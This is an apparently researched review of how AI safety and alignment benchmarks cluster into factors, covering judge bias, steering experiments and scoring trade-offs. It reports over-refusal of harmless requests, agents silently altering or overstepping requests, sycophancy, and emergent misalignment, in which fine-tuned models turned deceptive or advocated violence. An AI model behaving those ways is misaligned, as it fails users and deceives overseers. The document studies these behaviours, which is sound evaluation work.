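The first of the three factors is refusal strictness. Models' levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with levels on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A single dimension therefore describes all three benchmarks well, but moving a model in either direction along it improves results on some tests and worsens them on others. This factor resembles the readiness to act that accounted for most of the differences in UnderSpecBench.

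The second factor, truthfulness, was nearly independent of refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with a general factor covering all eight benchmarks, which should make refusal and truthfulness rise together. Some individual tests were still related, with AHB and TruthfulQA correlating at −0.56. The third factor, contextual harm, correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65.

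The evidence for exactly three factors is much weaker than the evidence against a single factor. Two of the three rest on only two benchmarks each. Truthfulness rests on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and contextual harm rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC. When a factor has only two tests, anything they share can look like an underlying ability. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the set that detect refusals by matching text, so the contextual harm factor could partly reflect the scoring method. "Truthfulness" is also an odd name for a factor that includes Do-Not-Answer, which consists of harmful requests. According to the paper, the factor names summarise the loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs.

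The tests for the number of factors disagreed too. Parallel analysis kept three factors when the researchers matched it to their method of factor analysis, but a version based on principal components kept two. They also fitted IRT models with one to four dimensions to 5,055 individual items. BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. Predictions for AI models left out of the fitting improved greatly with a second dimension, about half as much with a third, and only slightly with a fourth. The researchers say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three dimensions.

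### Safety mixed with other abilities

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers a wider range of tests. It analysed the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten on safety and six on general reasoning. The analysis used IRT with several dimensions and no information about what each benchmark was for. It found two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 named safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

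Six of the ten safety benchmarks correlated with the safety dimension at between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value. (The correlations are negative in Ai2's results, apparently because the dimension runs from safe to unsafe, but its direction is arbitrary.) This is the best evidence so far that many safety benchmarks measure much the same thing. Those six mainly test whether a model goes along with harmful or manipulative prompts, so the shared dimension may be close to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' refusal strictness.

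The other safety benchmarks were less consistent. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A model can fail its questions by losing track of who did what, without being prejudiced. XSTest, which combines harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, correlated with both dimensions. Scores on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak depended more on reasoning than on safety.

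Separating the dimensions improved predictions of individual answers but not rankings of models. BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average score on that benchmark. That single score was slightly better, though, for ranking models by their performance on unseen questions.

Even one benchmark can contain several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used data from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results. Three of the four relevant datasets were useless for this because almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with an overall pass rate of 67%, separated the 81 models. Its 398 usable items include 199 direct harmful requests,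 99 requests within a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and compared how well different statistical models predicted them. They used log-loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actual responses. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, while a model with a separate dimension for each type of request scored 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the true response rose from about 72% to 77%. The comparison doesn't show how many dimensions are needed, because seven dimensions based on the subject of the request did almost exactly as well as three.

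Much of this gain probably comes from the copyright items. Whether a model can recite song lyrics depends largely on what it memorised, which has little to do with its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The copyright dimension correlated with the other two at only 0.451 and 0.603, and Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions were less related to safety than the rest. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than one in all five repetitions. But log-loss improved only from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome rose by about one percentage point. The two dimensions correlated at 0.785, so one score for the remaining items would lose some information, but not much.

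Combining unlike abilities in one overall score can still distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall level on HarmBench and found 13 items that one company's models were significantly more likely to pass. When they matched the models separately within each type of request, only one such item remained, so the overall score may have created most of these differences. But they note that matching on a narrower set of items can also hide real differences between companies.

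Fitting a one-dimensional model to a benchmark doesn't test whether the benchmark measures only one dimension. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. AI models ranked almost the same by estimated level as by raw score, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But both rankings come from the same responses, so they would agree closely even if a benchmark mixed several abilities. Spagliardi and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as targeting different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence.

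### Why the counts differ

The four studies that tested for dimensions differ in almost every aspect of their design.

| Study | AI models | Tests | Scoring | Over-refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours | Grades from 1 to 5 | No separate test | One factor |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight safety benchmarks | Pass or fail | Included | At least two, preferably three |
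| Ai2 | 100 | Ten safety and six reasoning benchmarks | Right or wrong | Part of some benchmarks | Two |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | HarmBench | Pass or fail | Not included | More than one |

The choice of tests probably explains most of the disagreement. Factor analysis can find only the dimensions that its tests cover, and several tests of nearly the same thing will make their shared dimension look more important. Petrova and Burden list deception, deception resistance, strategic deception and deceptive alignment as separate behaviours, and do the same with privacy and privacy protection. Such overlaps raise the mean correlation and enlarge the first component. Ai2 found a reasoning dimension partly because it included six reasoning benchmarks, and says that a different mix could produce different dimensions.

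Tests with similar names can also measure different things. Honesty had a loading of 0.873 on Petrova and Burden's general factor, whereas truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal in the eight benchmarks. Petrova and Burden's honesty scenarios test conduct under pressure, as when the user insists that a failing business is sound. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, which it might do simply because it lacks the correct information. A model could answer factual questions well and still give in to a persistent user, so both results may be right.

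How tests are scored affects whether conflicts between aims remain visible. Petrova and Burden give a model the top grade only if its response is both appropriate and helpful, so a model that refuses too much should lose marks within each scenario. Their grade combines caution and helpfulness before the factor analysis begins. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used separate pass-or-fail benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so the conflict appeared as a negative correlation.

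Pass-or-fail scores also discard information. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if two LLM judges both gave it a perfect score, so a nearly perfect response counted the same as a terrible one. A different threshold might change the pattern. Their use of IRT guards against mistaking differences in item difficulty for an extra dimension, though.

Leaving out over-refusal can make a general factor look more desirable than it is. If a study tests only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Adding harmless requests reveals the over-refusal but doesn't necessarily add a dimension, since HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard all fit on one line with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. However, a higher position on that line is no longer better for every user.

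Finally, the number of factors found depends on which AI models are in the sample. If the models range from very poor to very good, almost any set of desirable behaviours will correlate. Suppose one factor explains 54% of the variation in each of two tests, so that the tests correlate at 0.54. Among models that differ only half as much on that factor, with everything else unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.23. A general factor that clearly separates the best models from the worst may therefore be of little help in comparing the few a buyer is considering.

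In Petrova and Burden's study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 had the highest average grades, at 4.66, 4.65 and 4.53, far above last-placed Mistral Large 3, at 2.92. Anthropic's models took the top two places but averaged 3.92 on robustness to attacks, compared with 4.43 for OpenAI's. A buyer who cared mainly about attacks would want to see the robustness scores, however strong the general factor was across all 24 models.

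Sampling had an even clearer effect in a study of models that researchers had deliberately made worse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered eight open-weight models. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each of 13 datasets of bad examples, such as insecure code and wrong financial advice. Such training can cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team measured how much eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, changed in each of the 104 copies.

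The first component captured 77.5% of the variation in these changes, and the second, mostly deception, captured 9.8%. This general component is even stronger than Petrova and Burden's, but the sample made a strong one likely, because every copy had undergone training meant to make it worse and the copies differed mainly in how much worse they became. Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each dataset, which left mostly differences between the eight original models. Ministral-3-14B went on average 56.5% of the way from its original rates of bad behaviour to the worst possible ones, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The 104 copies therefore provide much less independent evidence than 104 separately developed models would.

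Despite this strong general component, copies with the same overall score could behave quite differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of copies that had identical rates of misaligned answers on the eight questions researchers usually ask. In the typical pair, the largest gap on any one behaviour was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the full distance to the worst possible rate. Measurement error alone would produce a gap of about 0.07. The largest gap was most often in deception.

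The difference in tests explains why Petrova and Burden disagree with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues better than the range of models does, which can't be the main reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used models with one billion to about a trillion parameters, a range that should favour a general factor. Yet the average correlation between their benchmarks was only 0.10, against 0.54 between Petrova and Burden's behaviours. Studies of capability have disagreed in a similar way. Petrova and Burden cite an earlier analysis that found three factors in 29 language models' results on 27 tasks, whereas Ilić and Gignac found one general factor that explained 66% of the variation in 591 models' results.

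### How little of this concerns faithfulness to intent

None of these studies shows how many dimensions faithfulness to intent has, because very few of their tests measure it. In Petrova and Burden's set, the closest behaviours, with their loadings on the first component, are knowing when to act and when to seek guidance (0.820), balancing initiative with deference (0.702), accepting valid corrections (0.468), and respecting the order of authority among instructions (0.428). The component accounts for 67% of the variation between models in the first behaviour but only 18% in the last.

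These figures are very uncertain because the study covered only 24 models. The loading for the order of instructions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.71. The loading for accepting corrections may be low because nearly every model did well on it, which left little variation for any factor to explain. Four behaviours are also too few for parallel analysis to detect as a separate dimension in this sample, so the study could have missed a faithfulness factor.

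The safety benchmarks are even further from measuring faithfulness to user intent. When a user sincerely wants help with something harmful, a model passes HarmBench by refusing, which may follow the developer's rules but goes against the user's intent. OR-Bench-Hard is closer because it measures how often a model fails users by refusing harmless requests, but it doesn't test whether an answer matches what the user had in mind.

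In Ai2's collection, the test closest to measuring faithfulness to user intent is IFEval, which checks whether a response meets explicit requirements such as a word limit. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with general reasoning but only 0.34 with the safe end of the safety dimension. A model's safety score would therefore poorly predict whether it follows even explicit instructions, let alone unstated ones. Claude models ranked highest for alignment in Petrova and Burden's study, but in AlShikh's test of silent overrides, newer Claude models were by far the most likely to alter clear business requests without saying so. Because the two studies used different generations of Claude, they don't prove that the same model can be high in alignment and low in faithfulness, but they make it risky to use one as a substitute for the other.

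As of December 2026, no published factor analysis appears to measure faithfulness to intent as such, but *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) does examine parts of a user's intent separately. For each of 30 tasks, Peng wrote a prompt that specified eight parts, including the purpose, the audience and the method, then removed one part at a time. An LLM judge gave each output an overall grade and scored how well each part matched the full specification. Of the Chinese outputs, 25.7% got full marks overall despite substantial gaps in the parts, as did 58.6% of the English outputs.

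Some of these gaps aren't the models' fault, because in most of the prompts Peng had removed something the user wanted, so the model had to guess it. The results show that an overall grade can hide a missing part of the intent. Human raters gave 25 such outputs an average of only 3.12 out of 5. But Peng tested only six models, far too few to tell whether models that infer the audience well also infer the method well.

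Research on explicit instructions has the same gap. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scored models on 21 requirements and concluded that following instructions is not a single capability. Llama 3 models met the requirement to arrange text in lists with dashes at least 97% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 met it only 7% of the time. However, such uneven results are compatible with one general factor, because a one-factor model also allows for variation specific to each test.

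Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, gave 25 models 300 questions and scenarios and used factor analysis to build a self-report questionnaire from them. The models' answers didn't predict their behaviour. A clear set of factors in models' self-reports could therefore be useless for predicting which branches an agent will delete.

The main obstacle to a proper factor analysis is that too few models have been tested. UnderSpecBench and HiL-Bench each cover five or fewer, and Caldwell and colleagues tested only eight. Running UnderSpecBench once on 100 models would take 220,800 agent runs. An evaluator would also need several tests of each skill, preferably at least three, and would have to use the same harness for every model so that differences between harnesses weren't mistaken for differences between models.

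## What correlations between models cannot show

Petrova and Burden found that models that behave well in one way tend to behave well in others, and they attributed this to a general alignment factor. The correlations could come from a single disposition inside each model, but they could also come from how companies build and test models. More capable models may do better on every test. Companies that work on one behaviour may also work on the others. One judge may favour certain models whatever it is grading, and the tests may leave out behaviours that don't correlate with the rest. A developer needs to know which explanation is right, because training one behaviour should improve the rest only if they are connected inside the model.

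### More capable models

Many alignment tests require skill as well as good intentions. To check how much their factor reflected capability, Petrova and Burden compared 19 models' factor scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The correlation was 0.72, so capability could account for about 52% of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be between 16% and 78%.

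If the 52% figure is accurate, capability explains much of the pattern but not all of it. If capability is related to the behaviours only through the general factor, it contributes 0.52 × 0.54, or about 0.28, to the average correlation of 0.54 between two behaviours. Good behaviours would still clearly tend to occur together among equally capable models, with an average correlation of (0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.36.

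Capability is an obvious possible explanation for these correlations, because results on capability tests vary largely along one dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models' results on ten standard benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the first principal component explains about half the variation in a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. Scores on any alignment test that depends even partly on skill will partly reflect this dimension.

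*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that general capability largely explained the differences between models on many safety benchmarks. A company could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper recommended safety measures that don't rise with scale. Some already exist. Petrova and Burden point out that scores on MACHIAVELLI, a test of unethical behaviour in text-based games, were negatively correlated with capability, and that a later benchmark found no correlation between honesty and capability.

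Capability can also rise a lot without behaviour improving. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models with prompts that invite flattery or agreement with something false or unethical. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scores on a graduate-level science test rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, but average sycophancy barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.42 on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Two-thirds of the tests included an instruction to resist false premises, which left little room for improvement. But without that instruction, the three generations of Gemini averaged 1.90, 2.64 and 2.01, so the latest was no better than the earliest, and the middle one was clearly worse.

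### Companies that work on everything

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their correlations could exist because developers apply similar training to many behaviours. A company with a large alignment team might train honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation separately, while a company with a small team might neglect all three. The behaviours would then correlate across companies even if each depended on something different inside the model.

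The published grades suggest that the developer matters a great deal. Differences between the nine developers account for about 85% of the variation in the 24 models' average grades, whereas random groupings would account for about 35%. Anthropic's three models scored between 4.33 and 4.66, and Mistral's three between 2.92 and 3.16. Mistral Large 3 scored below Mistral Small 3.2, so model size can't be the whole explanation. Because models from the same developer tend to score alike, the 24 models provide less independent evidence than 24 unrelated models would.

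A common cause is still possible, because a company might train one broad disposition well or badly. Epoch AI describes the same ambiguity in capabilities, where two different explanations would produce much the same benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability.

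After removing the general dimension, Epoch AI found a second component. Models score highly on it if they are good at operating computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's at the other, hence the "Claudiness" of the title. The post connects this with Anthropic's focus on agents that write code, and treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world, since investment in one area evidently didn't improve everything else along with it. This evidence is weak because the component was only borderline significant, and because the analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

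### One judge for every test

Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation in Petrova and Burden's study. If it overrated some models because of their writing style, those models would score higher on every behaviour. If this bias accounted for 20% of the variation in each score, behaviours with nothing else in common would correlate at 0.20. To produce the whole average correlation of 0.54, it would have to account for 54% of the variation, which seems implausible because Claude's grades agreed well with human ratings. The researchers also found negligible favouritism when Claude graded Claude models. But a smaller bias could still have inflated the factor, and human raters might also favour confident, well-organised answers.

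Scoring several qualities of a response together can also cause a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every rating. Keough's main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, rated sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal in a single call. Responses rated more sycophantic also got worse truthfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.40. Keough warns that a halo effect could have produced this correlation, since nobody independently fact-checked the responses. The correlation also depends on only 6% of responses, because the other 94% got the best possible truthfulness rating.

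The number of dimensions can depend on who rates the responses. When Keough had people rate 73 of the responses, their ratings of sycophancy and of failure to refuse correlated at 0.71, whereas the judge's correlated at only 0.07. An analysis would therefore find something close to one dimension in the human ratings and two in the judge's. The human ratings deserve little weight, because the five raters were Keough, three relatives and one other person. The 73 responses were also unusual, because they were chosen for differences in the judge's repeated votes. But on a larger sample, three other LLM judges also rated the two qualities fairly separately, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.41.

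A high correlation between ratings doesn't prove a halo either, since a good essay may really be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 LLM judges of student essays. Raw correlations between traits were between 0.48 and 0.79, which the study attributes mostly to real differences in ability. To isolate the halo, it fitted a statistical model to the scores and correlated the parts of the scores that the model didn't explain. These leftover correlations averaged 0.26 across the LLM judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, they ranged from almost zero to about 0.26. A typical LLM judge therefore has a noticeable halo, but a much smaller one than the raw correlations suggest.

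Judging one criterion at a time should help, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses it as its main method. It doesn't help if the judge is biased towards a model's style, because the same style appears in every call. A researcher can address this by using different judges for different behaviours. An even better option is to have a program check which files an agent changed, as UnderSpecBench does, because the agent's prose can't affect the result.

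### Behaviours that nobody tested

Factor analysis also misses whatever its tests leave out, and popular benchmarks leave out much of the interaction between a user and a system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines how 16 well-known benchmarks cover eight aspects of this interaction. Two trained coders gave each benchmark a score for each aspect, with 0 meaning the benchmark ignored it, 1 that it touched on it, and 2 that it explicitly measured it.

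Only one benchmark, Rifts, explicitly measured how a model handles an underspecified request. Five others touched on this, and ten did not address it. Only one benchmark touched on whether users can control how the model reaches its answer, and none measured whether a response helps the user check the answer. TruthfulQA and IFEval, which both appear in the factor analyses of safety tests, scored 0 on all eight aspects. The coders agreed well overall (kappa = 0.87) but only moderately on underspecified requests (kappa = 0.58), because it was hard to decide whether a benchmark measured clarification or only involved it incidentally.

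Using real conversations doesn't solve the problem. WildBench draws its tasks from over a million chatbot logs, many of which must contain vague requests, but the audit gave it 0 for handling them because it scores a single final response against a checklist. The audit covers influential general benchmarks and omits specialist ones such as HiL-Bench, so it doesn't show that nobody measures clarification. But a factor analysis built from the popular benchmarks will almost entirely miss the skill of asking clarifying questions.

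Tests that cover a behaviour can still miss differences between models if they use only one prompt. Vishwarupe and colleagues scored three models from 0 to 2 on how well their answers helped users check them. With no special instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o scored similarly, at 0.42 and 0.33. When the prompt asked for assumptions, uncertainties and ways to check the answer, Claude's score rose to 2.00 and GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A factor analysis of the scores from the plain prompt would have had almost no variation to work with, so it would have missed this large difference. Each score is an average over only 12 conversations.

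A dimension that seems general sometimes fails to predict scores on unusual tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but their scores on one test, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to establish that the puzzles measure something separate. Still, the result shows why a dimension that accounts for 75% of the variation in ten popular benchmarks doesn't necessarily account for 75% of the variation in everything models can do.

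### Differences between models and changes within one

Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. The correlation between speed and mistakes is therefore negative across typists but positive within each typist, and the same kind of reversal can happen with AI models.

Suppose a researcher measures the percentage of tasks in which each of four models respects the user's limits and the percentage each finishes without help. Each developer can make its model more cautious or more eager, which raises one score and lowers the other.

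| Model | Cautious version: limits respected | Cautious version: tasks finished | Eager version: limits respected | Eager version: tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| B | 65% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| C | 75% | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| D | 85% | 75% | 75% | 85% |

The two scores correlate perfectly among the cautious versions and among the eager ones, and at 0.67 across all eight versions. The correlation comes entirely from whatever makes D better than A. Within every model, raising one score by ten points lowers the other by ten, so the correlation does not show that teaching a model to respect limits will help it finish tasks.

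Behaviours can also share a mechanism without being correlated across models. If all developers set that mechanism to the same level, it won't produce any correlation, even though changing it would affect several behaviours at once. To find out how behaviours are connected inside a model, researchers have to change something in it and see what else changes.

### Changing a model from the inside

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) did this for three behaviours that people easily confuse. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, when the model can give the right answer. Genuine agreement is repeating a true claim. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

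A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model was answering, a technique known as steering, and counted how often each behaviour occurred.

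In Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers tested, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points but also changed another behaviour by 7.9. Steering produced a sizeable and selective change at between 11% and 63% of layers, depending on the model and behaviour.

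The two kinds of agreement become separate only after the model's early layers. In early layers of Qwen3-30B, their directions were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The model apparently represents agreement first and the difference between true and false claims later. This helps explain how the finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues is compatible with earlier work that successfully steered "sycophancy" as a whole. A direction calculated from mixed examples overlaps with each of the separate directions, so steering along it changes the separate behaviors together.

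These experiments are strong evidence against a single sycophancy mechanism that always changes all three behaviours together. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because most of the examples were simple sums and facts with praise added artificially. On harder questions based on popular misconceptions, steering was still selective, but less so. And although researchers can change two behaviours separately, a company's training might still change them together.

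### Training that spreads

Research on emergent misalignment shows that training can change many behaviours at once. In the first experiment, which Domingues and colleagues recount, researchers trained GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make money and advocated eradicating humanity. A company's choice of where to invest can't explain this, because the researchers changed only one thing.

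In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on the right answers. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the first training and fell to 0.43 after the retraining. The models' stated preference for harmful options rose to 0.92 and then fell to 0.09, and their descriptions of themselves as harmful or dishonest also rose and then fell. Across 15 versions of the models, including some trained on insecure code, correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.79 to 0.90.

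After retraining in the repair phase, the models' stated intentions were nearly back to normal, but their behaviour was still much more harmful than normal. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which used the most harmful of ten responses. Even so, a high correlation across versions evidently didn't guarantee that the measures would recover together.

Domingues and colleagues provide a better-controlled test of how widely the damage spreads. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained copies of the models on the same prompts with good answers. These copies hardly changed, so the bad answers must have caused the damage. The damage was uneven. In Gemma-4-31B, deception moved on average 42.5% of the way to its worst possible rate, while no other behaviour moved more than 6.6%. Deception was already common in all the models, so its rate rose by less than 42.5 percentage points,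 but it's hard to see how one mechanism could raise deception and leave sycophancy and discrimination almost unchanged.

Several teams have looked for the shared mechanism directly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models trained on different kinds of bad advice, including risky financial advice. It found three attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text, in the same locations across the models. Activations from these heads in one model could partly replace those in another. Other researchers attribute the spread to a "misaligned persona" that narrow training strengthens. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations.

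Emergent misalignment is also more fragile than the dramatic examples suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. The models' apparent recovery, almost immediate after a few good examples, depended largely on the length of the responses. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the damage as broad but uneven. They used a model's activations from before the harmful training to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. How far the damage spreads therefore seems to depend partly on connections already in the model.

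Steering experiments support separate controls for a few kinds of sycophancy, and emergent misalignment experiments support shared influences on a wider range of bad behaviour. These findings are compatible because two behaviours can have separate controls and still respond to the same training. Neither set of experiments tested whether an agent asks good questions or respects unstated limits.

Damage to one trait may also spread to others more easily than improvement does. Vaugrante and colleagues found that training on correct trivia made models less harmful, but those models had just been damaged by training on incorrect trivia. The finding doesn't show whether training a normal model to respect limits would also make it better at asking questions.

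### An experiment that would decide

To test whether the parts of faithfulness improve together because they share a cause or because companies invest in all of them at once, researchers could take several models from different developers and train copies of each to improve at just one part. One copy would practise respecting unstated limits, another asking about unclear requests, another choosing the right targets and another carrying out instructions without undisclosed changes. Each would have a control copy trained on the same prompts but not taught the skill, as in the work of Domingues and colleagues. The researchers would then test every copy on all four skills and on general capability. Because they would choose what each copy learned, companies' investment habits couldn't explain gains in skills a copy wasn't trained on.

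In the earlier invented example, the loadings were 0.9 for targets, 0.8 for limits, 0.7 for asking and 0.6 for avoiding silent changes. Suppose training raises the limits score by 0.8 standard deviations. If it does so entirely by raising one common cause, that cause rises by 1 standard deviation, and the other scores should rise by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If the original correlations came only from companies' circumstances, the other scores should not change. If training one skill improves only certain others, that would suggest that improving some skills directly improves others, or that those skills share some of the same elements.

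If training one skill didn't improve the others, that wouldn't be decisive, because the copy might have learned a trick specific to the limits test. Training each skill in turn, by more than one method, would make that explanation less plausible. Improvement in the other skills could also mislead. A copy that only became more hesitant would break fewer limits and ask more questions, so the tests must include clear requests where the right response is to go ahead. Programs or the users themselves should do as much of the scoring as possible, because using one LLM judge for every skill could create the correlation being studied.

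With five starting models and one training method, this would take 20 trained copies and 20 controls, far fewer than Domingues and colleagues produced.

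## How several measurements become one number

Whether or not the parts of faithfulness share a cause, an evaluator who has measured them separately still has to pick a model. The simplest way to get one number is to subtract the bad from the good. Two of the rates that Ji and colleagues published for UnderSpecBench suit this: safe success, where the agent did only what the user wanted, and overstep, where it acted on the wrong object or went too far. An evaluator could combine them as

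score = safe success − w × overstep

where the weight w is the number of safe successes it takes to make up for one overstep. These are the scores at four weights:

| Harness and model | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode + DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 13.7 | −9.5 | −55.8 |
| OpenCode + Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 9.2 | −6.9 | −39.1 |
| Claude Code + Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 7.9 | −5.6 | −32.6 |
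| OpenCode + Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 5.9 | −8.1 | −36.0 |
| Codex + Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | −0.8 | −17.1 | −49.7 |

At a weight of 0, OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 is well ahead. At a weight of 1, it is fourth of five, and Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 is first. The lead changes at about 0.80, and above about 1.55 DeepSeek-v4 is last. The right weight depends on how bad an overstep is for the user, so more testing wouldn't settle it.

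### Choosing the weight

Suppose an agent scores 1 for a right action, −w for a wrong one, and 0 for doing nothing. If it is right with probability q, acting scores q − w(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above w / (1 + w). A weight of 1 therefore rewards acting when the agent is more than 50% sure, a weight of 4 when it is more than 80% sure, and a weight of 9 when it is more than 90% sure. This makes the weight easier to choose, because a programmer who couldn't name a value for w may well know how sure an agent should be before it deletes a branch.

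*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the same rule in reverse to train models that answer questions. The user states a confidence target p, and the model loses p / (1 − p) points for a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an index of factual reliability, sets the penalty at 1, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold may be reasonable for trivia, but few programmers would want a model to use it when deciding whether to delete something.

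At a weight of 1, all five scores in the table are negative, so an agent that never did anything would come first with a score of 0. Doing nothing beats all five configurations at any weight above about 0.795, and Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 leads the five only at slightly higher weights. So on the published figures, that configuration is never both the best of the five and better than having no agent. This is partly because the formula adds nothing for asking a question, which the configuration did in 44.5% of runs. If each question counted as a tenth of a safe success, it would already lead at a weight of 0.7, by 7.0 to 4.6. But the evaluator would then have to justify a second weight, and some of those questions were unnecessary.

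In other cases the leader stays the same over a wide range of weights. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied set of documents. It gave one point for a right answer, took away four for a wrong one, and gave zero for declining. It also penalised any answer to a question the documents didn't cover, even if the answer was true. Google's system had the highest plain accuracy, at 96.8%, but OpenAI's led at every penalty from 1 to 9, which covers required confidence levels from 50% to 90%. The researchers work for the maker of the third system, which came last at a penalty of 4, so self-interest doesn't explain the result. However, OpenAI's lead over Google at that penalty narrowly missed statistical significance, so it could be due to chance even though the ranking holds across the weights.

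Those systems weren't told the penalty, so a low score might mean only that their developers had assumed a smaller one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the required confidence in the prompt. An agent that could follow any such requirement would suit both cautious and impatient users, giving them less reason to rank the agents differently.

### Comparisons that hold at every weight

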